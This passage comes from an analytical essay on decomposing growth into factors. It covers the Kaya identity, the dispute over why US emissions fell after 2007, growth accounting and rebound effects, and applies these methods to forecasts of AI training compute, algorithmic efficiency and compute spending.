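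They also compared the scenarios with projections from the International Energy Agency, and the income growth forecasts were often similar. They warn against treating this similarity as reassuring, because the agency and the newer scenarios both drew on International Monetary Fund forecasts. The disagreement about carbon intensity, the agency's specialty, was more informative. In high-emission scenarios, coal use per person grew several-fold by 2100, while the agency expected it to fall.

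### Machines that already exist

Forecasters using the Kaya identity can assume any rate of decline in energy intensity, because the identity has no term for the power stations, factories and cars people already own. Kemp-Benedict (2011) argues in *Confronting the Kaya Identity with Investment and Capital Stocks* that this omission is serious for large economic changes, such as a move to low-carbon energy, which depend on both old equipment and new investment.

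Suppose the machines in a country's factories last 25 years, so that owners replace 4 per cent of the original stock each year, and that a new machine uses half as much energy for the same output. After ten years, 40 per cent of the machines will be new and energy per unit of output will have fallen by 20 per cent. A scenario in which it falls 5 per cent a year needs a 40 per cent drop over the decade. The factories would have to replace 80 per cent of their machines, which means scrapping many of them early and paying for twice as many new ones. Nothing in the four growth rates would alert the analyst to that cost. (Slow replacement has an advantage for forecasters, however. EIA thinks it is one reason that its projections of energy use are more accurate than its projections of prices.)

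Kemp-Benedict's solution adds investment and capital stocks to the identity, which makes it a sum of terms rather than a simple product, but it remains quick to use. *Past world economic production constrains current energy demands* makes a related criticism, that the Kaya identity "does not directly allow for dynamic interactions between terms". For example, a change in efficiency may affect income or energy use. The paper proposes an additional equation that links current energy use to past economic production and, unlike the identity, could turn out to be false.

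### In defence of splitting

Forecasters can build bad scenarios from factors, but splitting a scenario into its factors is also a very good way to find what is wrong with it. Burgess and colleagues could not have traced the excess emissions to income growth from total emissions alone. The total that O'Neill and Desai examined looked fine, and they could see the problem only by splitting it. The split also showed them where to look, since EIA's GDP projections started from those of an outside consulting firm.

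Writing down the factors can help forecasters spot an implausible assumption before events disprove it. Most of the scenarios that Pielke, Wigley and Green studied had energy intensity falling by more than 1 per cent a year. At exactly 1 per cent a year, it would fall by about 63 per cent over a century. They estimate that only about a fifth of that decline can come from changes in what the economy produces, such as a shift from manufacturing to services. The rest would require each industry to cut its energy use per unit of output by about 55 per cent. It is easier to debate whether such a cut is feasible than to debate a single projection of total emissions.

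Identifying the factor with the largest error does not by itself explain the error, and resolving disputes over the causes of past emissions takes more evidence than the decomposition provides. The diagnosis is also less reliable when one factor is the denominator of another, because a single mistake about GDP can look like two separate errors.

### Which of these problems apply to AI?

Forecasts of effective compute, like emissions forecasts, can go wrong by assuming that improvement will continue. An AI forecaster could use a frozen baseline to show how much the forecast depends on that assumption. In the earlier example of 4× yearly growth in compute and 3× in efficiency, effective compute grows 1,728× in three years. With frozen algorithms it would grow 64×, so the remaining factor of 27 is assumed algorithmic progress.

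Spending on AI plays much the same role as income in the Kaya identity, and a slump in spending would have lasting effects. If compute grew 3× a year for two years instead of the expected 4×, it would have to grow 5.3× a year for the next two years to return to the forecast level. A slump might also slow algorithmic research. Forecasts of compute and algorithmic progress would then both be too high, and a forecaster who treated their errors as independent would make the range for effective compute too narrow.

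The problem of existing capital applies to hardware, because companies keep using chips they bought in earlier years and need time to build data centres. It applies much less to algorithms, because developers can use a better training method in their next run if it works on the chips they already have.

Cancelling errors are a more serious problem when one factor is a residual. A mistake about training compute produces an opposite mistake about algorithmic efficiency, just as EIA's low estimates of GDP produced high estimates of energy intensity. In the earlier example, outsiders overestimated the latest training run, so they estimated yearly growth of 5× in compute and 6× in efficiency when the true figures were 2.9× and 10.4×. Both pairs multiply to 30×, but a forecaster who corrects the compute figure and keeps the old efficiency figure will predict only 17× a year, which is worse than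 making no correction.

Energy analysts eventually found their offsetting errors because government statisticians measure both energy use and GDP, and dividing energy use by GDP gives the true intensity. AI forecasters can check their predictions of spending, chip sales and benchmark scores. But nobody measures effective compute, so they can check a prediction of algorithmic efficiency only by estimating it again, often with the same method and the same uncertain compute figures.

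## Does a factor's share of growth show what caused the growth?

A factor's share of growth describes what happened in the past. If compute made up 60 per cent of growth, we can infer that growth would have been 60 per cent lower had compute stayed flat only if the other factors would still have grown as they did.

In a diagram of this condition, one arrow runs from training compute to effective compute and another from algorithmic efficiency to effective compute, with no arrow between the two factors. Freezing one factor then does nothing to the other, so a factor's log share is the share of growth that freezing it would have removed. In the year when compute grew 4× and efficiency 3×, freezing compute would then have removed 56 per cent of the growth.

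If training compute also affects efficiency, because researchers learn from large runs, then freezing compute slows efficiency too, and the loss is greater than 56 per cent. If efficiency affects compute instead, compute's share is still correct, but efficiency's is too small because it omits the growth from the compute spending that better algorithms attract.

A third thing can also drive both factors. Suppose enthusiastic investors fund both chips and researchers, and neither factor affects the other. Compute and efficiency will still rise together for years. If a rule caps training compute but leaves research budgets alone, efficiency still triples and the loss is 56 per cent. If investors lose interest, compute may stay just as flat while efficiency only doubles, and the loss is 72 per cent. So a forecaster has to know why compute stopped growing to estimate the loss.

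People who accept that a decomposition does not show causes can easily forget it. *Decomposing CO2 Emissions with the Kaya Identity* (2026), from the University of L'Aquila, says in its introduction that the identity does not estimate causal relationships, but also recommends it there as a way to "diagnose the root causes of emissions growth".

### Why did American emissions fall after 2007?

Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in the United States fell by about 11 per cent between 2007 and 2013, from 6,023 to 5,377 million tonnes. The two obvious possible causes were a deep recession and new drilling methods, which produced so much cheap shale gas that power companies burned less coal. Most commentators attributed the fall to the gas.

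Feng, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Drivers of the US CO2 emissions 1997–2013*, split the change in emissions into six factors: population, consumption per person, the mix of goods people consumed, the inputs industries used (the "production structure"), energy intensity and the fuel mix. They averaged the results over the possible orders of changing the factors. Emissions fell 9.9 per cent between 2007 and 2009, and they attributed 53 per cent of the reductions to lower consumption, 30 per cent to production structure and 17 per cent to the fuel mix. They concluded that the recession was the main reason for the decline and the switch from coal to gas played a minor role.

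The result spread as a claim about causes. The news release *Economic slump, not natural gas boom, responsible for drop in CO2 emissions* (2015) stated that the whole decrease from 2007 to 2013 "was caused by the global financial recession". In *Recession rather than shale gas caused US carbon cuts*, Evans (2015) noted that the finding could matter politically because advocates of gas had been citing the fall in emissions.

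Kotchen and Mansur (2016), in *Reassessing the contribution of natural gas to US CO2 emission reductions*, used the same decomposition but treated 2007–2013 as one interval instead of three, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The figures below are percentage changes in emissions. The last column does not exactly equal the sum of the others, probably because the base years differ.

| Factor | 2007–09 | 2009–11 | 2011–13 | 2007–13 |
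|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | −7.1 | +2.2 | +1.2 | −3.9 |
| Production structure | −4.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −6.1 |
| Fuel mix | −2.3 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −4.4 |

Consumption fell sharply and then partly recovered, while the fuel mix kept getting cleaner. Over the full six years, the fuel mix therefore did more than consumption to reduce emissions. Kotchen and Mansur attributed 28.8 per cent of the reductions to the fuel mix. They argued that the low emissions during the recovery needed explaining, rather than the drop during a recession.

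Feng, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to 'Reassessing the contribution of natural gas'*, answered that combining the years hid the immediate cause, since nearly all of the decline happened by 2009. That is true, but the two kinds of interval answer different questions. Two-year intervals show what was pushing emissions down when they fell, while a six-year interval shows how the last year differed from the first. Neither shows what emissions would have been in 2013 without the recession or without shale gas.

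The recession was not itself one of the six factors, so the other disagreement was about which factors reflected its effects. If it acted only through consumption, it accounts for 25 per cent of the six-year reductions. Feng and colleagues replied that it had probably changed the production structure too, since industry's use of inputs from energy-intensive sectors such as chemicals and metals fell sharply. If all of the production-structure effect is also attributed to the recession, its share rises to 65 per cent. But Feng and colleagues had earlier noted that part of that effect came from American companies moving dirty industries abroad, which might have happened without the recession.

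Gas is just as hard to match with a factor. Renewables supplied 47 per cent of the improvement in the power sector's emissions per unit of electricity, so Feng and colleagues cut gas's share of the total decline to roughly 15 per cent. They also suggested that power companies might have built more renewables if gas had been expensive, in which case the true effect of gas was even smaller. But gas plants turn fuel into electricity about 20 per cent more efficiently than coal plants, so some of the benefit of gas is counted under energy intensity.

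Kotchen and Mansur tried two methods that don't use the six factors. In one, they calculated what emissions would have been if each unit of electricity from coal and gas had remained as dirty as in 2007. By this method, gas accounted for 28.2 per cent of the net fall in emissions. The match with the fuel mix's 28.8 per cent is partly luck, because the 28.8 is a share of all the reductions, before subtracting the emissions that population growth added. As a share of the net fall, the fuel mix accounted for nearly 40 per cent.

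Their other method, a statistical model of how power-sector emissions respond to the relative prices of coal and gas, attributed between 20 and 41 per cent of the decline to cheap gas. This is better causal evidence than any of the shares, because gas became cheap largely for reasons unrelated to emissions (though the recession may also have lowered its price). But the model holds electricity from non-fossil sources fixed, so it can't show whether cheap gas kept wind and solar farms from being built. Gas probably made a substantial contribution, and the recession explains why the fall was so sudden, but the decomposition alone could not have established either.

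### Factors that cannot move separately

In the emissions dispute, we could at least imagine one factor changing while the others stayed fixed. Sometimes one factor cannot change without a corresponding change in another. Dietzenbacher and Los (2000) call such factors fully dependent in *Structural Decomposition Analyses with Dependent Determinants*.

Suppose a country has no foreign trade, and its companies spend 60 cents of every dollar of output on goods from other companies. The other 40 cents are value added, which goes to wages and profits. If companies cut their purchases to 50 cents, value added has to rise to 50 cents. The usual decomposition calculates the effect of the cut in purchases while holding value added at 40 cents. The dollar then adds up to only 90 cents, a situation Dietzenbacher and Los call "nonsensical".

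In their alternative, one step moves money between purchased inputs and value added while keeping the mix of inputs the same, another changes the mix, and a third changes final demand. When they applied it to Dutch data for 1972–1986, the negative contribution of value added per unit of output shrank to a tenth of its former size, and the contribution of purchased inputs changed sign. The contribution of final demand barely changed.

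An interaction term does not solve this problem, because it measures how the actual changes in two factors combined and can be large even when the factors are independent. The dependence that worries Dietzenbacher and Los comes from a constraint that an analyst has to know about before starting the decomposition.

AI companies face constraints of this kind too. A company with a fixed stock of chips can't enlarge its final training run without taking chip time from something else, such as experiments. If the final run's share of the chips rises from 10 per cent to 20, the share left for everything else falls from 90 per cent to 80. A calculation that doubles the final run and holds research fixed therefore requires more chips than the company has. This matters less when the total stock is growing quickly, and more when a cap or a shortage stops it from growing, which is when people want the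 counterfactual.

### Looking for causes with statistics

Several researchers have tried to use statistics to determine which Kaya factors affect others. *Evaluating the Causal Relations between the Kaya Identity Index…* (Hwang, Um and colleagues, 2020) uses mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on an outcome passes through another variable. For example, economic growth might affect emissions by changing energy intensity. An analyst estimates that path by multiplying the effect of growth on intensity by the effect of intensity on emissions.

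Hwang and colleagues found no strong or even statistically significant mediating effects for the Kaya factors. The factors could still matter, because the data may have been too noisy to detect their effects. Mediation analysis also gives a causal answer only if no unmeasured influence drives both the factor and emissions. Finally, the factors are ratios of the variables whose effects they are supposed to transmit, which makes the separate path through each factor hard to interpret.

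Another approach is to look at timing. A variable X "Granger-causes" Y if past values of X help predict Y after allowing for Y's own past. With a single lag, the analyst estimates

Yₜ = a + b·Yₜ₋₁ + c·Xₜ₋₁ + error

and tests whether c is zero. Ortega-Ruiz, Mena-Nieto and colleagues, in *CO2 emissions and causal relationships in the six largest world emitters*, applied both this test and an LMDI decomposition to China, the United States, the European Union, India, Russia and Japan between 1990 and 2018. The decomposition made economic growth the main reason for rising emissions. Yet GDP Granger-caused emissions only in Japan.

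These results are compatible. If factories burn more coal in the same year that they produce more goods, then last year's emissions already reflect last year's GDP, and adding GDP to the equation may not improve the prediction. The Granger test can therefore miss a strong effect that happens quickly. It can also find an effect that isn't there, just as a falling barometer helps predict rain without causing it. With at most 29 yearly observations for each economy, the test will also miss many slow effects.

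Ortega-Ruiz and colleagues also found that energy intensity Granger-causes GDP in the developed economies. The logarithm of intensity is the logarithm of energy use minus that of GDP. If the equation for predicting GDP already includes past GDP, testing whether past intensity improves the prediction is mathematically the same as testing whether past energy use does. The finding may well be real, but reading it as "efficiency drives growth" would be risky. The same problem arises in a Granger test on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, because efficiency is effective compute divided by training compute.

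### What growth accounting credits to capital

Economists have argued about the meaning of a residual for much longer than AI forecasters have. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, describes the standard method, which Robert Solow set out in 1957. Solow began with a production function,

output = A × F(capital, labour)

where A rises when the same capital and labour produce more. In growth rates, this gives

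growth of A = growth of output − s_K × growth of capital − s_L × growth of labour

Here s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Solow used them as weights, assuming that each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. An AI forecaster similarly calculates growth in algorithmic efficiency by subtracting growth in training compute from growth in effective compute. The weight on compute is 1 by the definition of effective compute.

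The residual, A, includes measurement errors and anything the analyst left out, as well as new inventions and better organisation. People often call it "technology", but the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". Hulten cites a study of American electrical machinery between 1960 and 1980 in which economists attributed only 35 per cent of the residual to technical innovation and another 42 per cent to economies of scale. Those economies of scale resemble the gain an AI developer gets from using an existing algorithm in a larger run.

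Better measurement can shrink a residual. In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches revised the American figures for capital and labour, and productivity growth almost disappeared from the data. Edward Denison later showed that part of their result came from the years they chose and from an adjustment based on electricity use, and that the residual was still far from zero. Revisions like these change the shares without changing what happened in the economy. If AI analysts could count better training data as a separate input, the share credited to algorithms would fall too.

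Even a perfectly measured residual can understate the effect of technology, because better technology makes investment more profitable. In a simple growth model, let g be the growth of output per worker and suppose capital per worker grows at the same rate in the long run. If capital's share of income is a third, then

g = growth of A + ⅓g, so g = 1.5 × growth of A

When A grows 1.2 per cent a year, output per worker grows 1.8 per cent. Growth accounting attributes 1.2 points of that to technology and 0.6 to capital, so technology's share is 67 per cent. But without better technology, output per worker would not have grown at all in the long run, so the third attributed to capital also depended on growth in A.

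In Hulten's figures for American private business from 1948 to 1996, productivity grew 1.2 per cent a year and output per person grew 2.3 per cent, so productivity's share of the growth was 52 per cent. If capital had responded as in the simple model, productivity would have been responsible for about 78 per cent. The higher figure depends on an assumption about investors' behaviour that can't be tested with the accounts.

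Better algorithms may attract spending on compute in the same way. If compute would have grown 2.5× instead of 4× without the tripling of efficiency, freezing efficiency would have removed 63 per cent of the year's growth, though efficiency's log share is 44 per cent. If compute also helps researchers find algorithms, as in the earlier case where freezing it removed 84 per cent of the growth, the two effects add up to 147 per cent. Shares that must add up to 100 per cent therefore cannot represent both effects.

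Extra investment also complicates estimates of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. The evaluation group METR attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) lowers that share to less than half by counting the extra research compute that more productive researchers would have justified. But if Anthropic bought that compute because of AI, a full causal account would attribute some of its effect to AI.

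### Can algorithms dominate if compute matters most?

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are consistent because a factor's share of growth doesn't measure its importance.

A factor's log share depends on how much the factor grew. Suppose that efficiency grows 10× in a year and training compute grows only 1.2×, so that effective compute grows 12×. Efficiency's log share is 93 per cent and compute's is 7 per cent. Halving the compute in the final run would halve effective compute, as it would if compute had grown 4×. If compute had not grown at all, its share would have been zero, even though a developer can't train a model without it.

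The two statements are also about different uses of compute. A split of growth in model capabilities normally counts only the compute used to train the models themselves, whereas researchers also use compute for experiments, most of which never produce a released model. Suppose a company keeps its final training runs the same size for a year and uses thousands of new chips to test ideas. Any resulting improvement counts as algorithmic, even if researchers could not have found it without those chips.

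Growth accounting has the reverse problem. Hulten notes that national statistics for capital and labour already include the machines and people that companies use for research, so the residual includes only the results of research beyond its own cost. The usual AI split leaves research compute and researchers out of the compute factor, so it counts all their results as algorithmic efficiency. Developers spend a great deal of money to improve algorithmic efficiency, so it is clearly not "manna from heaven", as economists sometimes describe the residual.

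None of this proves that Kaplan's second statement is right. Talented researchers might be scarcer than chips, or much of the progress might have been possible with fewer experiments. Both of his statements could be true whether halving research compute would halve the pace of algorithmic progress or slow it by only a tenth.

### Evidence that would support a causal claim

The most direct evidence would come from changing one factor on purpose. Developers already do this when they train the same kind of model with different amounts of compute. These experiments show how compute affects performance when the method is fixed, but not how it affects the discovery of new methods. To measure that, a company could randomly assign research teams to large and small compute budgets, wait six months, and test both groups' methods at the same training scales.

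Randomly assigning compute budgets to teams would remove the bias that arises because better teams tend to get more chips. But teams talk to each other, so the small-budget teams would benefit from the large-budget teams' discoveries, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of compute. It would also measure only the effect of a shortage at a few teams, which could differ from the effect of an industry-wide cap, because under a cap no team would have a large budget for others to learn from.

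Accidents can sometimes substitute for experiments. A data-centre fire or a late chip delivery may reduce one developer's compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of its researchers. If its yearly efficiency growth falls from 4× to 2× while growth at similar developers falls from 4× to 3×, its growth would probably have fallen to 3× without the accident. The shortage therefore reduced its yearly multiple by a third, from 3× to 2×. This calculation assumes that the developers would otherwise have followed the same trend and that the accident affected efficiency only through compute. The second assumption would be false if, for example, a fire also kept the researchers from working for a month.

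The shale boom worked as a partial natural experiment because it changed the price of gas for power companies that weren't involved in it. An export restriction on chips would be a weaker experiment for AI because it can affect research in ways other than limiting compute, for example by making it harder to hire people. It also gives developers a reason to look for methods that need less compute. That response belongs in an estimate of the restriction's total effect, but it would distort an estimate of how useful compute is for research.

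Where neither kind of evidence is available, a forecaster can write a structural model, with one equation for how compute affects algorithmic discovery and another for how better algorithms affect spending on compute. Fitting these equations to past trends is difficult because, when compute and efficiency both rise smoothly, a model in which compute drives efficiency can fit as well as one in which efficiency drives compute. Hulten warns of a similar problem in estimating production functions, because capital and labour depend partly on output. To tell the two models apart, a forecaster could fit both to data from before a chip shortage, use each to predict how far efficiency growth would fall, and compare the predictions with what happened.

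## Does greater efficiency reduce spending on compute or raise it?

A developer that finds a way to train the same model with half the compute can spend half as much, or it can spend the same amount and train a better model. It may even spend more if the better model would earn enough. Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Greater efficiency made steam power cheaper, which led factories to use far more of it.

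The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that people lose by using more. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient one should save 10 kilowatt-hours with the same use, but if the owner runs it more and uses 1 extra, the rebound is 10 per cent. If the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, which is called backfire, total use rises, as it did with Jevons's coal.

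Academic work on the subject dates from the late 1970s, according to *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025). The economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes argued that efficiency measures might not reduce energy use as planned. Harry Saunders later worked out conditions under which better efficiency raises a whole economy's energy use, and called the idea the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate.

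Rebound can be direct, indirect or economy-wide. Direct rebound occurs when the owner of an efficient car drives more. If she spends the money she saved on a flight, the fuel for the flight is indirect rebound. Economy-wide rebound includes both, along with the effects of changes in prices and growth. When many people buy efficient cars, oil gets cheaper and other people burn more of it. In AI, direct rebound could be a larger training run or more agents. If a developer gives up some of its rented chips instead, the rent may fall and other companies may use them.

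### Three elasticities

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and w the price of one operation. A unit of effective compute then costs w/A. If demand for effective compute has a constant price elasticity η, developers buy

E = k · (w/A)^(−η)

where k stands for everything else that affects demand. Physical compute, C, is effective compute divided by efficiency:

C = k · w^(−η) · A^(η−1)

If chip prices and k stay the same, doubling efficiency therefore multiplies physical compute by 2^(η−1). It multiplies spending by the same amount.

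| Elasticity η | Effective compute | Physical compute and spending | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 0.71× | 41 per cent |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 100 per cent |
| 1.5 | 2.83× | 1.41× | 183 per cent |

Without rebound, physical compute use would fall by 50 per cent. In the first row it falls by only 29 per cent, so rebound cancels 41 per cent of the expected saving. In the last row developers use more compute than before, an outcome called backfire.

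Gillingham and colleagues say that an elasticity of 0.5 means a rebound of 50 per cent, but this holds only for very small gains in efficiency. At the same elasticity, the rebound is 41 per cent for a doubling of efficiency and 24 per cent for a tenfold gain. Energy studies usually consider gains of a few per cent, so their rebound percentages can't be applied directly to the much larger gains in AI.

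When hardware gets cheaper, by contrast, developers always buy more operations, because halving w multiplies physical compute by 2^η. Spending still rises only if η is above 1. If η is 0.5, halving w reduces spending by 29 per cent.

The formula can also be used to find the elasticity implied by some earlier examples. In one, compute grew 4× in a year but would have grown only 2.5× if efficiency had not tripled. If chip prices were constant, that implies an elasticity of about 1.43.

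### How large is the rebound in energy use?

Gillingham and colleagues put direct rebound for driving and household electricity at 5 to 40 per cent, with most studies finding 5 to 25. They think total rebound, including economy-wide effects, will rarely exceed 60 per cent, and they find no convincing evidence of backfire.

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 studies that used general-equilibrium models, which simulate how all the industries and households in an economy adjust to a change. The average rebound was 58 per cent in those studies and 71 per cent in 12 studies that used other methods. Three of the 12 estimates were above 100 per cent. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. Their averages are close to or above what Gillingham and colleagues consider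 a likely maximum, but both reviews suggest that efficiency usually saves some energy.

Economy-wide rebound is hard to measure because, as Gillingham and colleagues explain, the ideal experiment would compare two worlds, one with the efficiency gain and one without. We can observe only one, in which energy use and efficiency have both risen for a century, along with incomes and the number of things that use energy. Nobody has found a reliable way to separate the effect of efficiency on energy use from the effects of these other changes.

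Researchers can create two worlds in a model, but the answer depends heavily on their assumptions. Backfire is possible in Saunders's model because energy-intensive goods are assumed to be perfect substitutes for other goods. If producers instead had to combine energy and other inputs in fixed proportions, rebound would be zero. Brockway and colleagues report a rebound of more than 100 per cent in a model of Scotland and about 30 per cent in one of the whole United Kingdom. The gap arises largely because Scotland exports so much of its electricity. Another study's estimates for individual countries ranged from minus 2,716 per cent in Brazil to 636 per cent in Indonesia, so the averages of such studies deserve some caution.

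Another difficulty is that efficient products often differ from the old ones in other ways. Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican programme that helped households replace old appliances. Electricity use fell by only 7 per cent after households replaced a refrigerator and rose after they replaced an air conditioner, perhaps because the new machines were larger or quieter. Such differences are normal in AI, because developers often use a better training method to make a better model, which people then use for new things.

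### Epoch AI's case for higher spending

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier V3. DeepSeek had trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, and some commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. A few weeks later, Epoch AI argued that algorithmic progress would probably raise spending on compute, both in dollars and as a share of the economy.

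Epoch AI did not rest this on Jevons, since most energy studies find a rebound below 100 per cent. It argued that the answer depends on how easily AI can replace other things people buy, including labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, cheaper AI will take a larger share of total spending. (While AI is a small part of the economy, this elasticity is nearly the same as η.)

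It gave two reasons to expect more spending. A better algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the run will produce a more capable model. Cheaper AI services also lead companies to use AI in place of other inputs, such as workers. The first reason applies only to methods that still help at the largest scales. Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's main innovations to do so, but distillation mostly helps other developers catch up.

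The history of computing supports part of this argument. Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from a negligible share of American output in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000. But the share fell after the dot-com crash and was about 0.6 per cent when Epoch AI wrote. Computing kept getting cheaper, but people who already had a computer and a phone had less reason to buy another.

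The same could happen to AI. Epoch AI thought it would if progress stalled at chatbots, since nearly everyone would soon have a good one. But it expected AI to get past this limit by learning to do people's jobs. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American output, so if AI could replace all human labour, spending on compute might rise a hundredfold as a share of the economy. This part of the argument depends on what AI will be able to do, which we can't infer from the history of computer prices.

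Epoch AI also pointed out that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. It said this contradicted the idea that algorithmic progress reduces spending, but spending could have risen for other reasons despite such a reduction. In the earlier example, compute grows 4× and efficiency 3× in a year, with constant chip prices. An elasticity of 1.5 fits these numbers if other causes raised demand 2.3×, and an elasticity of 0.5 fits them if other causes raised demand 6.9×. In the second case, spending quadrupled even though better algorithms made it 42 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

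A similar problem affects an example in *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks. It cites Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. Some of those uses might have come without the gains. But if better algorithms made a new use possible, they caused some of the growth in k, and the price elasticity alone will understate their effect on spending.

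### Demand since DeepSeek

Spending has not fallen since R1. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept tripling or quadrupling their spending on compute each year. Customers are also spending more in total, even though tokens are much cheaper. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved during 2025 and that the number of tokens used grew to 5.5 times the earlier level.

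If the lower price caused all of that growth, the elasticity was about 2.5. But Bain also attributes the growth to agents that use more tokens for each request. If use would have tripled at the old price, the price cut caused only a 1.8-fold increase, and the elasticity was about 0.87. The same figures can therefore be consistent with either backfire or a partial saving. Tokens are also a poor measure of compute, since a token from a large model takes more operations than one from a small model.

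By September 2026 the evidence was more mixed. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The average price American businesses paid for a million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. Yet the top 1 per cent of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August.

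Part of that fall in price happened because customers switched to cheaper models, as Citadel Securities (2026) had suggested of an earlier fall in a spending index. Such switching lowers the average price even if no seller has cut its prices, so the data don't show how customers respond to a discount. Tunguz, in *There’s not enough AI*, argues that total use of chips will keep growing as long as cheaper models take on the work that customers can't afford to give to the best ones. That is possible, but by his figures the premium models cost 13 times as much as the cheapest tier, so a customer who switches from premium to cheapest has to use 13 times as many tokens to spend the same amount.

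A planned discount gives somewhat better evidence. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, offered OpenAI's Terra and Luna models at half price from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenAI also cut its own prices on 30 July, which brought the total discount to 60 per cent for Terra and 90 per cent for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6× for Terra and 13.8× for Luna. Use of Sol, an OpenAI model whose price did not change, rose only 1.1×. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

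Much of this was competition between models, however. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose by 7.1 percentage points, and roughly three quarters of that came from other companies' models. (Shares add up to 100 per cent, so this doesn't show how much total use grew.) The end of the half-price offer should have doubled both prices, but average daily use over the next six days was 1.38 times as high as during the offer, which is hard to explain with a simple demand curve. Perhaps customers had tried the models while they were cheap and were still building them into their products.

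*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also uses OpenRouter data and estimates short-run elasticities just above 1, which it nonetheless interprets as limited scope for a Jevons paradox. When one seller cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other sellers, so total demand responds less than that seller's sales do. Demand may respond more in the long run, because companies need time to find uses for cheap AI.

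Studies of ordinary cloud computing don't settle the matter either. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, found one elasticity estimate of 1.2 for 2013, but more recent estimates are mostly between 0.5 and 0.94. Small differences around 1 matter a lot when prices fall steeply. In a 2026 version of their study, Demirer and colleagues report that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. With everything else unchanged, such a fall would halve spending if the elasticity were 0.9 and double it if the elasticity were 1.1.

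### When chips or money run short

So far, the algebra has assumed that developers can buy as many chips as they like at a constant price. Suppose instead that the quantity supplied has an elasticity of σ, so that a 1 per cent rise in price brings σ per cent more compute to market. Setting supply equal to demand gives

C ∝ A^(σ(η−1)/(σ+η)) and w ∝ A^((η−1)/(σ+η))

With η = 1.5, doubling efficiency has these effects:

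| Supply of compute | Price per operation | Physical compute | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited at a constant price | 1× | 1.41× | 1.41× |
| Elasticity of 1 | 1.15× | 1.15× | 1.32× |
| Fixed | 1.26× | 1× | 1.26× |

When the supply of compute is fixed, developers' attempts to buy more only raise the price. If η were 0.5, they would still use all the chips, but the price would halve. So the fact that every chip is in use doesn't show that efficiency has raised demand. The rental price of a chip is more informative, provided nothing else has changed.

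Supply seems to be limiting the use of AI. Citadel Securities expects most businesses to rely on simpler models "until physical constraints are eased", and OpenAI said in July 2026 that meeting demand required more compute and compute that was more productive.

Investors' budgets can also limit rebound. A developer that has raised $10 billion for compute may spend all of it whether or not its algorithms improve, as if η were exactly 1. Greater efficiency then gives it better models, but its spending rises only if investors are impressed enough to provide more.

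Efficiency gains that push token prices down might also make the next data centre harder to finance. Roytburg reports a warning from Morgan Stanley that up to $300 billion of bonds could be at risk if token prices fall. These bonds finance data centres for companies that rent out chips.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models' demand for compute has no natural saturation point, since a model can always use more to search further or check its work. But customers stop paying when the improvement isn't worth the price, which may happen long before the answers stop improving. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee.

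### When spending raises the price of chips

Spending also affects hardware price-performance. If AI companies suddenly spend more and chip makers can't expand quickly, some of the extra money goes into higher prices. With a supply elasticity of 1, doubling spending raises the price per operation by 41 per cent and buys only 41 per cent more compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending then accounts for 200 per cent of the growth in compute and price-performance for minus 100 per cent, even though the increase in spending caused the fall in price-performance.

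The price rise can hide technical progress. If better chip designs would have raised operations per dollar 1.35× at the old level of spending, the 41 per cent price rise turns that gain into a fall of about 5 per cent. An analyst who sees only prices may conclude that chip design has stalled.

Comparing prices with manufacturing costs would help to separate the effect of a shortage from changes in the chips themselves. A chip that costs $4,000 to make and sells for $10,000 has a gross margin of 60 per cent. If a shortage lets the maker raise its margin to 75 per cent, the price rises to $16,000 and operations per dollar fall by more than a third, with no change in the chip. This comparison can still miss part of a shortage, because a buyer may pay the usual price but wait months for delivery.

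Over a longer period, high prices give manufacturers a reason to build factories and design better chips. Gillingham and colleagues similarly expect oil supply to respond much more to price in the long run than in the short run. Measured price-performance might therefore grow slowly during an AI boom and quickly once new factories open. If the factories open just as spending slumps, a forecaster who extrapolates both trends from the boom will overestimate spending and underestimate price-performance.

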